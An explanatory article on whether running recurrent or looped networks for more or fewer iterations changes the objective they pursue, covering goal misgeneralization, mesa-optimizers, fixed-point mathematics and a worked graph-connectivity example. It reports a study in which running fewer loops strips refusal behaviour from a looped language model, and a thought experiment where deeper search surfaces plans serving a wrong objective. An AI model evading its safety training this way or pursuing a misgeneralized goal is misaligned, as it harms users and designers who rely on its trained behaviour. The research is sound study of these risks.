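# Does giving a recurrent network more iterations change which objective it pursues?

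## What extra iterations are, and what would count as a change of objective

A recurrent network is a neural network that applies the same block of weights repeatedly, each time to the output of the previous pass. The number of passes isn't fixed the way the number of layers is in an ordinary network, so an engineer can train with thirty passes and run the network with three hundred. This is useful because hard problems can get more computation than easy ones without new weights or further training.

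Most research on such networks measures how much the extra passes improve accuracy. But training can also give a network something that works like an aim, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Extra passes might make the network better at what it already does, or they might change what it is doing. Accuracy on the designers' task does not distinguish these cases very well, because a network that becomes good at the wrong task can score as badly as one that has stopped working.

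### One formula for several kinds of network

Older recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, so the length of the input fixes the number of steps. The networks at issue here keep working on the same input. Two equations describe nearly all of them:

$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, x) \qquad\qquad y_k = h(s_k)$$

The input x might be a maze or a sentence. Each application of the shared block f is an iteration, or loop. The latent state s_k is the vector or grid of numbers that the network holds after k iterations, and the readout h turns it into an answer y_k. The readout works after any iteration, so the network has an answer at k = 1 as well as at k = 1,000, though not necessarily a good one. The training depth is the number of iterations used in training, and the test depth is the number used when running the trained network.

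Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, studied about the simplest version, using small convolutional (image-processing) networks that solve mazes, chess puzzles and running sums of bits. In the design they started from, the maze enters once, through the initial state, and f then receives only its own output. Such networks tend to lose information about the problem over many iterations, so they fed the original maze back in at every pass, which is input injection, though they call it "recall". Input injection affects which problem the network solves. When they swapped in the latent state from another maze partway through a run, the network with input injection went back to solving the maze it was receiving as input.

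The transformer, the design behind most language models, normally sends text through a stack of layers that each have their own weights. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, four repeat, and two produce the prediction, so 32 iterations amount to 132 layers of computation. The latent state begins as random noise, and the encoded text re-enters at each iteration. The number of iterations varied randomly during training, with a mean of 32. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which repeat the whole stack up to four times in training. The text enters only at the start, so f no longer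 depends on x once x has set the starting state.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that networks of this kind tend to settle, so that after enough iterations another one hardly changes the state. A state that another iteration leaves unchanged is a fixed point, s* = f(s*, x), and a deep equilibrium model computes its answer from this fixed point. Instead of looping, the model can use a standard numerical solver to search directly for a solution of f(s, x) − s = 0. The counterpart of extra iterations is then running the solver longer. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write both kinds of network with the same block and readout, differing only in whether the readout receives the last state computed or the fixed point.

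Recurrent reasoners are small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating a latent state. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. Its latent state has two parts, a current answer and a scratch area. The network updates the scratch area six times, using the question, the current answer and the scratch area itself, and then updates the answer once. Three such rounds make one step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. Under the formula, each update is an iteration, for a total of up to 336, but the paper counts only the 16 steps. Iteration counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

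In game-playing agents whose state carries over between moves, extra iterations before the first move can affect the whole episode. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained recurrent agents on games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Before each move, the agent's block runs N times on the same view of the board (N was 3 in the version that did best overall). The state left over from one move is the starting state for the next, so it holds a memory of the game as well as work on the present position.

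### What can still change when the weights do not

Running a trained network for more iterations doesn't change its weights. The functions f and h and the input also stay the same, but the latent state changes, and the answer can change with it. We can write the whole computation at test depth k as one function from input to answer, F_k(x) = h(s_k). A single set of weights then gives a family of functions, F_1, F_2, F_3 and so on, which need not agree. For example, the output might comply with a request after two iterations and refuse it after four.

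Training directly shapes a network's behaviour only at the depths it runs, and it may cover a given depth for one skill but not for another. Ouro's language training scored the prediction after each of its four loops. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that safety training, by contrast, takes place at one depth. A model can therefore be trained to do arithmetic at two loops without being trained to refuse harmful requests at that depth. So the question about extra iterations also applies to running fewer.

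A network can also keep track of how long it has been running. Although f does not receive k as an input, the latent state can store a count of iterations. Bansal and colleagues designed their training partly to prevent behaviour that occurs only at a specific iteration, such as the fifth. They ran the block for a random number of iterations, then trained the network to start from the resulting state and improve on it over a random number of further iterations.

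A recurrent network's objective could be in the block f or in the latent state. If f contains a fixed rule for what counts as progress, more iterations apply that rule more times. If the objective is part of the latent state, for example as a marked target square, an iteration can overwrite it. The formula allows both, so we need evidence about particular networks to tell which is true of them.

How much a network's behaviour can change in later iterations depends on where its latent states go. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move towards under iteration, and it is spurious if it reads out as a wrong answer. Researchers judge convergence by the residual, the distance between one latent state and the next. They call a network path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. Once the state reaches a fixed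 point, further iterations don't change it, so the network's output for that input is final.

### Training loss, intended objective, learned objective

The word "objective" can mean several things. The training loss is the quantity that training lowers, such as the mismatch between a predicted path and the correct one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, training instead aims to raise a reward. The intended objective is what the designers wanted. It can differ from the loss or reward because a computer has to be able to calculate those. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives the reward for an agent that uses Guez and colleagues' design: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box put on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The designers want finished levels, but an agent can earn most of the small rewards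 for placing boxes on a level that it has made unsolvable. Stating a goal that is a poor stand-in for the intended one is usually called goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not at answering correctly.

A trained network's learned objective is what its behaviour tends to bring about, where one aim explains that behaviour well. It can differ from the intended objective even when the loss has no flaws, because training checks only what the network does on the training inputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary maze agent rewarded for reaching doors. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same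 reward. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which objective the agent had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

Two years after the red doors, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a trained agent. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and ran to the end of the level.

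A level with a moved coin is a conflict case, a test input on which two candidate objectives require different outputs. One conflict case is rarely enough to identify the learned objective. "Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit what the agent did, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the behaviour.

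The CoinRun agent could still get through levels competently after the change. Competence is how well a network achieves an objective, whichever objective that is. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an objective that differs from the intended one but matched it in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise its failure is one of ability. The paper illustrates both kinds of failure with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward. When the agent's view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map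 and did nothing coherent.

A behavioural definition of an objective doesn't require a goal to be written somewhere inside the network, as Shah and colleagues say explicitly. This is convenient while nobody can yet read a network's internals. A known weakness is that the definition can apply trivially. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The definition therefore depends heavily on the proviso that one aim must explain the behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this proviso exact by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a device following fixed responses. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for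 an agent that had got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

Researchers can now measure what an agent pursues with less work. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects and fitted a single score per object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although training had not required such consistency. For simple agents, at least, one can therefore estimate what an agent pursues in new situations.

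The CoinRun agent was a feedforward network that did the same amount of computation for every frame, and a new input revealed its learned objective. Extra iterations instead keep the input the same and move the latent state to values it never reached in training.

### Good behaviour that depends on limited reasoning

The argument that more computation by itself could bring out a wrong objective also goes back to Hubinger and colleagues. They discuss mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves run a search, comparing possible outputs by a criterion of their own called the mesa-objective. Training selects a network based on the outputs of this search, without directly checking the mesa-objective. They define suboptimality alignment as the case where the mesa-objective is wrong but the network still does well in training because an error or limit in its reasoning happens to lead to good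 results. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans well until it discovers the mistake.

In another of their examples, a system can achieve its mesa-objective through a simple strategy or a complicated one, and only the simple one also suits the designers. At first the system finds only the simple strategy and behaves well. Once it has run long enough to find the complicated one, it stops behaving well.

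The formula shows how this could happen in a looped network. Suppose that the block carries out a search, and let P_k be the set of plans it can reach after k iterations. The readout gives the plan in P_k that scores highest on the learned objective O. At a training depth of 10, that plan also scores well on the intended objective U, so the training loss is low. At a test depth of 20, the search has more plans to choose from, and one of them may score higher on O but badly on U. The output would then switch to that plan, even though the weights and O are unchanged.

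The objective did not change, judged by the criterion inside the search. An observer who saw only the outputs, one depth at a time, might well think it had, because "pursues U" described the behaviour well at 10 iterations and poorly at 20. Comparing the two depths shows that O accounts for the behaviour at both, while U accounts for it only at 10. The network was also not being deceptive at 10 iterations, because its plan was the best one the search had found. The title of a later forum post, *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, reflects this.

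This is still a thought experiment, and it requires a network that runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that recurrent networks are more likely than most to run one, because a stored state lets a network build on intermediate results. They also hypothesised that weight sharing is one of the pressures towards compact solutions, which can include a general search procedure.

### Four outcomes to tell apart

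If a trained network behaves differently at different test depths, we need evidence to choose among four descriptions of the difference.

1. The same objective served better. The intended objective explains the answers at every depth, and only competence rises. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes that went on to solve 74% of 201 × 201 mazes when they ran for far more iterations. For a recent case, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites work in which the Tiny Recursive Model, run far beyond its training budget, keeps solving more of the hard Sudokus.

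2. A fixed but wrong objective becoming visible. One aim or rule explains the answers at every depth, but it is not the intended one. Knutson and colleagues studied a maze solver that had approximately learned to fill in dead ends, a rule that finds the path in a maze without loops and fails in a maze with them, however many iterations it gets.

3. A disposition that itself depends on the iteration count. The network remains competent, yet what it tends to do with its competence differs from one depth to another. Azizi and colleagues found that an Ouro model at two loops instead of four kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

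4. Plain breakdown. Past some depth no aim explains the output, because the latent state has drifted somewhere the readout cannot use. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues that lacked input injection collapsed in this way when they ran for too long.

A curve of accuracy against iterations cannot distinguish these cases. Accuracy could rise because the network serves the intended objective better, or because it pursues a wrong objective that still agrees with the intended one on the test inputs. A drop in accuracy from running too many iterations is called overthinking, whatever the cause. The usual explanation is breakdown, but a search that found a better plan for the wrong objective would produce the same curve. Distinguishing the two requires testing the network on conflict cases, where the objectives favor different outputs, at more than one number of iterations, and checking that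 it can still do the intended task.

It is hardest to distinguish a fixed wrong objective from a disposition that depends on the iteration count. Any behaviour that varies with the iteration count can be described as pursuing one fixed objective if the objective may mention that count, as in "refuse, but only from the third iteration on". In the same way, a bottle cap can be described as pursuing the objective of keeping water in the bottle. Attributing a single objective is justified when it is simpler than the list of behaviours it replaces and predicts behaviour in new conflict cases, at iteration counts that nobody used to infer it.

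A change in a model's competence can also look like a change in its objective. Azizi and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless requests by reading the Ouro model's latent state after one loop, nearly as well as at full depth, so a lack of this information does not explain why the two-loop model refuses less often. Their data suggest that the later loops turn the information into a refusal. One could describe the two-loop model as less disposed to refuse, or as unable to complete a refusal in so few loops. "Disposition" is a more cautious word than "objective" here, because a changed refusal rate is not enough to show a changed objective.

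## Mathematical results on what repeated computation converges to

Mathematicians have long studied what happens when the same function is applied repeatedly, and some of their theorems apply directly to recurrent networks. For certain kinds of block, these theorems determine where extra iterations lead. They also make it possible to build small networks that have a wrong end point, but where the error goes unnoticed at the number of iterations used in training.

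### Contractions

A contraction is a function that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. The block f is a contraction if there is a number q below 1 such that, for every pair of states s and s′,

$$\lVert f(s,x) - f(s',x)\rVert \le q\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

If the update function f is a contraction, meaning that for a given input it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, Stefan Banach's 1922 fixed-point theorem guarantees that f has exactly one fixed point s* for that input and that repeatedly applying f converges to s* from any starting state. Such a network is therefore path independent.

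The theorem also gives an error bound. Each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so the steps still to come after iteration k add up to at most a geometric series:

$$\lVert s_k - s^*\rVert \le \frac{q^k}{1-q}\,\lVert s_1 - s_0\rVert$$

Suppose q is 0.9 and the first step has length 1. After 30 iterations the state is within 0.42 of the fixed point, and after 100 it is within 0.0003. If the network was trained at 30 iterations, any number of extra iterations can move the state by at most 0.42. If the readout gives the same answer everywhere within that distance, extra iterations cannot change the answer.

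A second form of the bound uses the residual, the length of the last step, which is easier to measure. The distance to the fixed point is at most q/(1 − q) times the residual. For q = 0.99 that factor is 99, so a state with a residual of 0.001 could still be 0.099 from the fixed point. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the state is near the fixed point unless one also knows roughly how strongly the block contracts.

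Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce contractions. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) measured how much the layers can stretch a state in 30 trained networks of the kind that Bansal and colleagues introduced. Most of the layers could lengthen it, which lets the latent state grow at every iteration until the numbers overflow. To prevent this, they made the block a contraction by design. They divided each layer's weights by slightly more than the layer's largest stretching factor, and they replaced the old design's sum of the previous and new states with a weighted average. The path that carries the original input needs no such limit, because the input stays constant during the run.

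Bear and colleagues keep the contraction factor q only just below 1. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so information about one corner of a large maze needs many iterations to reach the opposite corner, and a strongly contracting network would settle before it arrived. Keeping q close to 1 makes the error bound loose. The network is guaranteed to converge to a unique fixed point, but whether that point reads out as the right answer depends on training.

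A contraction is also useless without input injection. If the input enters only through the starting state, f doesn't depend on x, and the network ends at the same fixed point for every input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that when a network without input injection is not a contraction, its fixed points are isolated and countable for almost all settings of the weights, and finite in number if the state stays within bounds. The input can then only select which of these fixed points the network reaches. This selection is hard to learn, because near an attracting fixed point the final state hardly responds to small changes in the input, so training gets almost no signal.

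Labovich's small looped transformers without input injection solved none of the running-sum problems in any configuration. They were trained on 32-bit sequences and tested on 512-bit ones, so the end points learned for the short sequences were of little use for the long ones. Some configurations did better on chess and Sudoku, where the problem size stays the same.

When a network uses input injection and its update is a contraction, the weights and the input determine the end point, and further iterations only move the state closer to it. Bai and colleagues didn't have this guarantee for their deep equilibrium models. To find the fixed point reliably, they advised using "stable and constrained" blocks, for example with normalization layers that limit the range of the output.

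### When the iterations minimize something

A process can converge without minimizing anything of interest. Gradient descent, the standard method for lowering a function E, moves the state a little way in the direction in which E falls fastest. With the step size absorbed into E, the rule is s′ = s − ∇E(s). A block f therefore carries out gradient descent if some function E satisfies

$$s - f(s,x) = \nabla E(s)$$

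When such an E exists, extra iterations have a definite mathematical objective, which one could write down and compare with what the designers wanted.

Whether such a function exists depends on the Jacobian of f, the table of numbers J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the output changes with component j of the state. If f is the gradient of a function, J contains that function's second derivatives. These don't depend on the order of differentiation, so J must be symmetric, with entry (i, j) equal to entry (j, i). Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) explain in *A characterization of proximity operators* that a smooth function on an open convex region is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric throughout the region. The same test applies to s − f(s, x), because its Jacobian is symmetric exactly when J is.

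This test is hard to pass because a network with a thousand numbers in its latent state has about half a million pairs of Jacobian entries that must match, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them to. The problem arose in image reconstruction, where a common method repeatedly applies a denoiser, a program that removes noise from a picture. Its inventors had presented the method as minimizing an explicit function. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, proved that if the Jacobian of the denoiser f is not symmetric, no function has x − f(x) as its gradient. According to the survey *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025), most denoisers in real use fail the symmetry condition, including those based on deep networks. The methods still work well, so repeated computation can perform a task well even when its steps don't follow the gradient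 of any function.

A contraction always reduces the distance to its own fixed point, whether or not its Jacobian is symmetric. But reducing this distance is an objective only in a trivial sense, since every convergent process can be described this way and the description can't be used to predict anything until the fixed point is known.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, turned the problem around and designed a block that passes the test. A typical equilibrium network updates its state z by σ(Wz + Ux + b), where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants and σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Its Jacobian is DW, with D a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, and this is generally not symmetric. They use the same weights a second time, transposed:

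$$f(z) = W^{\top}\sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$$

The Jacobian becomes WᵀDW, which is symmetric for any W. Suppose also that σ never decreases, that its slope is at most 1, and that W lengthens no vector. Their Theorem 1 then states that f is a proximity operator. This means that f(z) is the vector u that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert u - z\rVert^2 + \varphi(u)$$

for some fixed function φ, a compromise between lowering φ and staying close to the present state. Keeping the present state is always among the options and costs φ(z), so an iteration can never raise φ. The theorem gives the function explicitly:

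$$\varphi(z) = \psi^*(z) - \tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2, \qquad \psi(z) = \sum_i \tilde\sigma\big([Wz + Ux + b]_i\big)$$

Here σ̃ is the integral of σ, and ψ*(z) is the largest value of ⟨z, u⟩ − ψ(u) over all u. The function φ is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and the fixed points of the block are exactly the minimizers of φ.

In a network of this type, more iterations do not change the objective. Every iteration works on the same function φ, which depends on the weights and the input but not on the iteration count. However, φ is a function of latent vectors and does not include labels such as "cat" or "lorry". Training has to choose the weights so that the minimizer for a picture of a cat is read out as "cat". If training fails at this, the network can minimize φ perfectly and still give the wrong label.

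If W shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor, f is a contraction and has one fixed point. The guarantee is weaker if W preserves the length of some vectors, because φ can then have many minimizers, and which one the network reaches depends on the starting state. Xie and colleagues adjust the iteration so that it reaches the minimizer that does best on a second criterion, which the designer chooses.

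The other weakness appears when the block contains several such layers in sequence, because their composition is usually not a proximity operator. With two layers, the fixed point still minimizes a convex function. With three or more, there is an extra term from passing each layer's output to the next in a circle. This term fails the Jacobian condition because rotating three or more items, unlike swapping two, is not a symmetric operation. The paper suggests that the fixed point can still "loosely" be treated as a minimizer. Its best result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 91.0%, but that network had five layers, so the accuracy is not evidence about networks with an exact objective.

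### Cycles and competing fixed points

Without these conditions, a network may never settle, even if it has only one fixed point. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, note that an ordinary deep equilibrium model may have no fixed point or several. They restrict the weights to guarantee exactly one, while still allowing non-symmetric weight matrices. They warn that simply iterating the network may still not reach that fixed point.

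A network with two numbers in its state is enough to see why. Let the state be (u, v) and the update

$$u' = \max(0,\; 2 - v), \qquad v' = \max(0,\; u)$$

This belongs to Winston and Kolter's class, and its only fixed point is (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the state moves to (2, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2) and back to (0, 0), tracing the corners of a square centred on the fixed point. No function of the state can fall at every iteration, because the state returns to its starting value after four. If the readout is u, the outputs are 2, 2, 0, 0, repeating forever. Someone who compared only depths 2 and 4 would get outputs of 2 and 0 from the same weights, and might suspect that the objective had changed.

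Winston and Kolter solve this by taking shorter steps. If each new state is halfway between the old state and the block's output, this network's state spirals in to (1, 1) and the readout gives 1, a value that the plain loop never produces. So the limit can depend on the method of computation as well as on the weights, and running a solver for longer may not be equivalent to looping for longer.

An update can have several fixed points even when the gradient condition holds. The one-number update z′ = tanh(2z) has a 1 × 1 Jacobian, which is automatically symmetric, and it descends a function with two minima. A positive start leads to about 0.96 and a negative start to about −0.96. The update is not a contraction, so a single fixed point isn't guaranteed. If a network decodes two such end points into different answers, the starting state determines which answer it gives, and in a network like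 Huginn the starting state is random noise. Some trained puzzle solvers do have spurious attractors.

### A correct answer on the way to a wrong limit

The safe case has a gap as well, which a network with one number in its state and two weights is enough to show. The update is

$$z' = az + bx, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

and the designers want the output to equal the input x. They train at depth 2 only. The second iterate is b(1 + a)x, so the loss is zero whenever b = 1/(1 + a). A whole curve of weight settings satisfies this equation, and training at depth 2 cannot distinguish between them. The outputs below are multiples of x.

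| a | b | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | grows without limit |

For any a strictly between −1 and 1, the limit is x/(1 − a²). The limit equals x only if a = 0, and it can be arbitrarily large.

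In the row with a = 0.5, the block is a contraction with q = 0.5, so it has a unique fixed point and the error bound applies. It also satisfies the gradient condition, and each iteration lowers the squared distance between z and 4x/3. The network still moves away from the right answer, x, after depth 2, because z moves toward 4x/3 from the first iteration and passes x at depth 2, where training measured the loss.

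Of the four descriptions in the previous section, the fixed but wrong objective fits this example, if so small a system can be said to have an objective. The example has the same form as the search that finds a better plan for the wrong aim at depth 20. The network moves towards 4x/3 at every depth and outputs x at only one.

Training at more depths helps. If the loss covers every iterate, the first forces b = 1 and the second then forces a = 0, which makes every output correct. Training at depths 2 and 3 would also be enough. Depths 1 and 3 would not, because a = −1 and b = 1 give outputs that alternate between x and 0 and are correct at every odd depth. This supports choosing the number of iterations at random during training, as Geiping and colleagues did for Huginn. The argument is weaker for a real network, because a network with billions of weights can be correct at every depth used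 in training and still drift beyond them.

Real looped networks show something similar when training doesn't fully determine their behaviour. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares repeated training runs on binary addition, tested on longer numbers than those in training. Accuracy varied little between runs for ordinary transformers, with a standard deviation of 0.009 for a 3-layer model and 0.005 for a 60-layer one. For looped transformers, the standard deviation was 0.087 with 20 loops and 0.122 when the number of loops matched the input length. Some looped runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after them. The parallel isn't exact, because the inputs also became harder. But this variation is what one would expect if many solutions fit the training data and chance decides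 which one a run finds.

### A trained network with a window of useful depths

Nothing in the one-number example determines which value of *a* training produces. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a richer network. They calculate exactly what training produces in that network, and then how the trained block behaves at any depth.

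The task is graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. For every pair of vertices, the network has to determine whether a path of edges connects them. A component is a group of vertices that can all reach each other but can't reach any vertex outside the group. Long chains are hard because the network starts with information only about which vertices are neighbours.

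The input to the network is a matrix P that describes a random walk on a graph. At each step, the walker moves to each neighbouring vertex with probability 1/(2d), where d is the largest number of neighbours any vertex has, and otherwise stays where it is. The entry of P for vertices i and j is the probability of going from i to j in one step, and Pᵐ gives the same probabilities for m steps. As m grows, Pᵐ approaches a matrix in which the walker is equally likely to be at any vertex in the component where it started and is never outside it. The network is trained to output this matrix.

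The network is a looped transformer reduced to one attention layer, which combines its state with itself and so multiplies matrices. Each loop cubes the state. After T loops the network has therefore simulated 3ᵀ steps of the walk. Its two weight matrices contain N² numbers each, for a graph with N vertices, but under the assumptions of the analysis only a single number derived from them affects the output. Yang and colleagues call it γ. Their formula for the state after T loops amounts to a weighted average:

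$$H_T = c_T\,P^{3^T} + (1 - c_T)\,E, \qquad c_T = \gamma^{(3^T-1)/2}$$

Every entry of the uniform matrix E is 1/N, so E contains no information about the graph. If γ is 1, the weight c_T is always 1 and the network computes the pure random walk. If γ is slightly less than 1, each loop mixes in some of E.

The ideal value for running at any depth would be 1. Training at a fixed depth K gives something else, because after 3ᴷ steps the walk is still a little uneven, and a small admixture of the uniform matrix reduces the squared error that remains. The training loss is

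$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\left[\kappa\,(1-c_K)^2 + \delta_K\,c_K^2\right]$$

Here κ is the average number of components in the training graphs, minus one, and δ_K is the average squared error of the pure random walk after K loops. The first term is the cost of blurring the components together, and the second is the cost of the unfinished walk. The best compromise is c_K = κ/(κ + δ_K), which corresponds to

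$$\gamma_* = \left(1 + \frac{\delta_K}{\kappa}\right)^{-2/(3^K-1)}$$

Theorem 1 states that training converges to this value exponentially fast from any symmetric, positive starting weights. The value is below 1 whenever δ_K is above zero. This small bias is the correct solution to the training problem, just as a = 0.5 was at depth 2. The training loss is computed only at the last loop, so it does not penalize the bias's effects in later loops.

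To get yes-or-no answers, the readout computes a score for each pair of vertices, H_ij divided by the square root of H_ii H_jj, and outputs "connected" if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Two different errors are possible. With too few loops, the walk has not reached the far end of a component, and the network misses connections. With too many, the uniform matrix dominates and the network reports connections between separate components. Yang and colleagues prove that every answer is correct if the test depth T lies strictly between

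$$\log_3\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{n(1+\tau)}{1-\tau}}{-\ln\rho}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \log_3\!\left(1 + \frac{3^K-1}{\ln(1+\delta_K/\kappa)}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\tau N}{(1-\tau)\,n}\Big)\right)$$

Here n is the number of vertices in the largest component of the test graph, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, which measures how slowly the walk evens out. The lower endpoint depends only on the test graph and the threshold, while the upper endpoint also depends on training, through K, δ_K and κ.

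### The window worked out for one example

Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with a block trained at 3 loops on a graph of eight separate 4-vertex paths and tested on a graph of two separate 16-vertex paths. Both graphs have 32 vertices, and the threshold is 0.5.

With eight components, κ is 7. After 27 steps, the squared error on a 4-vertex path is about 0.00019, so δ₃ is 0.00155 for all eight together. The best weight on the random walk at the training depth is then 0.99978, and γ is 0.999983. Such a small deviation from 1 would be hard to notice by inspecting the trained network.

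For the test graph, n is 16 and ρ is 0.9904. The lower endpoint is log₃(3.87/0.00965) ≈ 5.46, and the upper endpoint is log₃(129,000) ≈ 10.71, so the formulas guarantee that every depth from 6 to 10 works. They give only sufficient conditions, so a depth outside this window might also work. Calculating the scores directly from the formula for H_T shows that depth 5 does.

| Loops | Score for the two ends of one path | Highest score for vertices on different paths | Answers |
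|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | misses connections |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 | misses connections |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.00 | all correct |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | all correct |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | all correct |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 | every pair "connected" |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | every pair "connected" |

Yang and colleagues say that 6 loops succeed and "fewer or more" fail. Taken literally, this is stricter than their own formulas, which put 6 near the lower edge of a fairly wide range of loop counts that succeed.

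The failure at 11 loops is abrupt because the bias compounds. The formula for c_T implies that each loop turns the weight c into γc³. This rule has an unstable fixed point at 1/√γ, here about 1.0000085, and any small distance from it roughly triples at each loop. The network starts just below this point, at c = 1. The weight is still 0.994 after 6 loops, but it falls to 0.61 after 10, 0.22 after 11 and 0.01 after 12.

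The same formulas certify depths 3 to 11 for the eight short training paths, but at 12 loops the network gets these wrong too, so the failure doesn't require new or harder inputs.

### Why the limit is not a new goal

If the loops continue, the state converges to the uniform matrix and every score tends to 1. There are good reasons not to describe this as the network first aiming to find the components and later aiming to connect everything.

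The bounds in the paper imply that by the 12th loop, the trained block outputs "connected" for every pair of vertices in every graph with 32 vertices, so its output no longer depends on the graph. Pursuing an objective competently means producing different outputs in different situations, as the CoinRun agent did when it dodged enemies on its way to the wall. A constant output serves the objective "connect everything" only in a trivial sense. Testing the block on conflict cases could not reveal more about its objective, because it would give the same answer in all of them.

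The internal quantities also change far more smoothly than the answers do. The score for pairs of vertices on different paths rises from the first loop onwards, and the answers switch suddenly between loops 10 and 11 because all these pairs have nearly the same score and cross the threshold together. Someone looking only at the outputs would see perfect accuracy followed by a complete change of behaviour, but the formula for H_T, with the same γ throughout, accounts for both.

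Plain breakdown is therefore the best of the four descriptions, although the cause of this breakdown is known exactly. A γ below 1 is a fixed, slightly wrong rule whose effect becomes visible with depth, much like the limit of 4x/3 in the one-number example. But the one-number network still computes a definite function of its input and could be used to multiply by 4/3, whereas the connectivity network has erased its input.

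The erasure also depends on the network's design. This network receives the graph only as its starting state, without input injection, so nothing restores the information that the loops remove. Labovich's result on networks without input injection concerns the same weakness. A connectivity network that received the graph again at every loop could have a different fixed point for each graph, so it might behave quite differently in the limit.

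### How far the result reaches

Training the block with more loops postpones the failure. Less of the walk is left unfinished, δ_K shrinks, γ moves closer to 1, and the formulas still certify every depth they certified before. Yang and colleagues measure a graph's hardness by the lower endpoint of its window, in loops. They prove that, for suitably regular families of training graphs, a single test depth chosen from the training problem alone solves every graph whose hardness is below that depth. The number of loops this allows beyond K grows in proportion to H · 3^(K−H), where H is the hardness of the hardest training graph.

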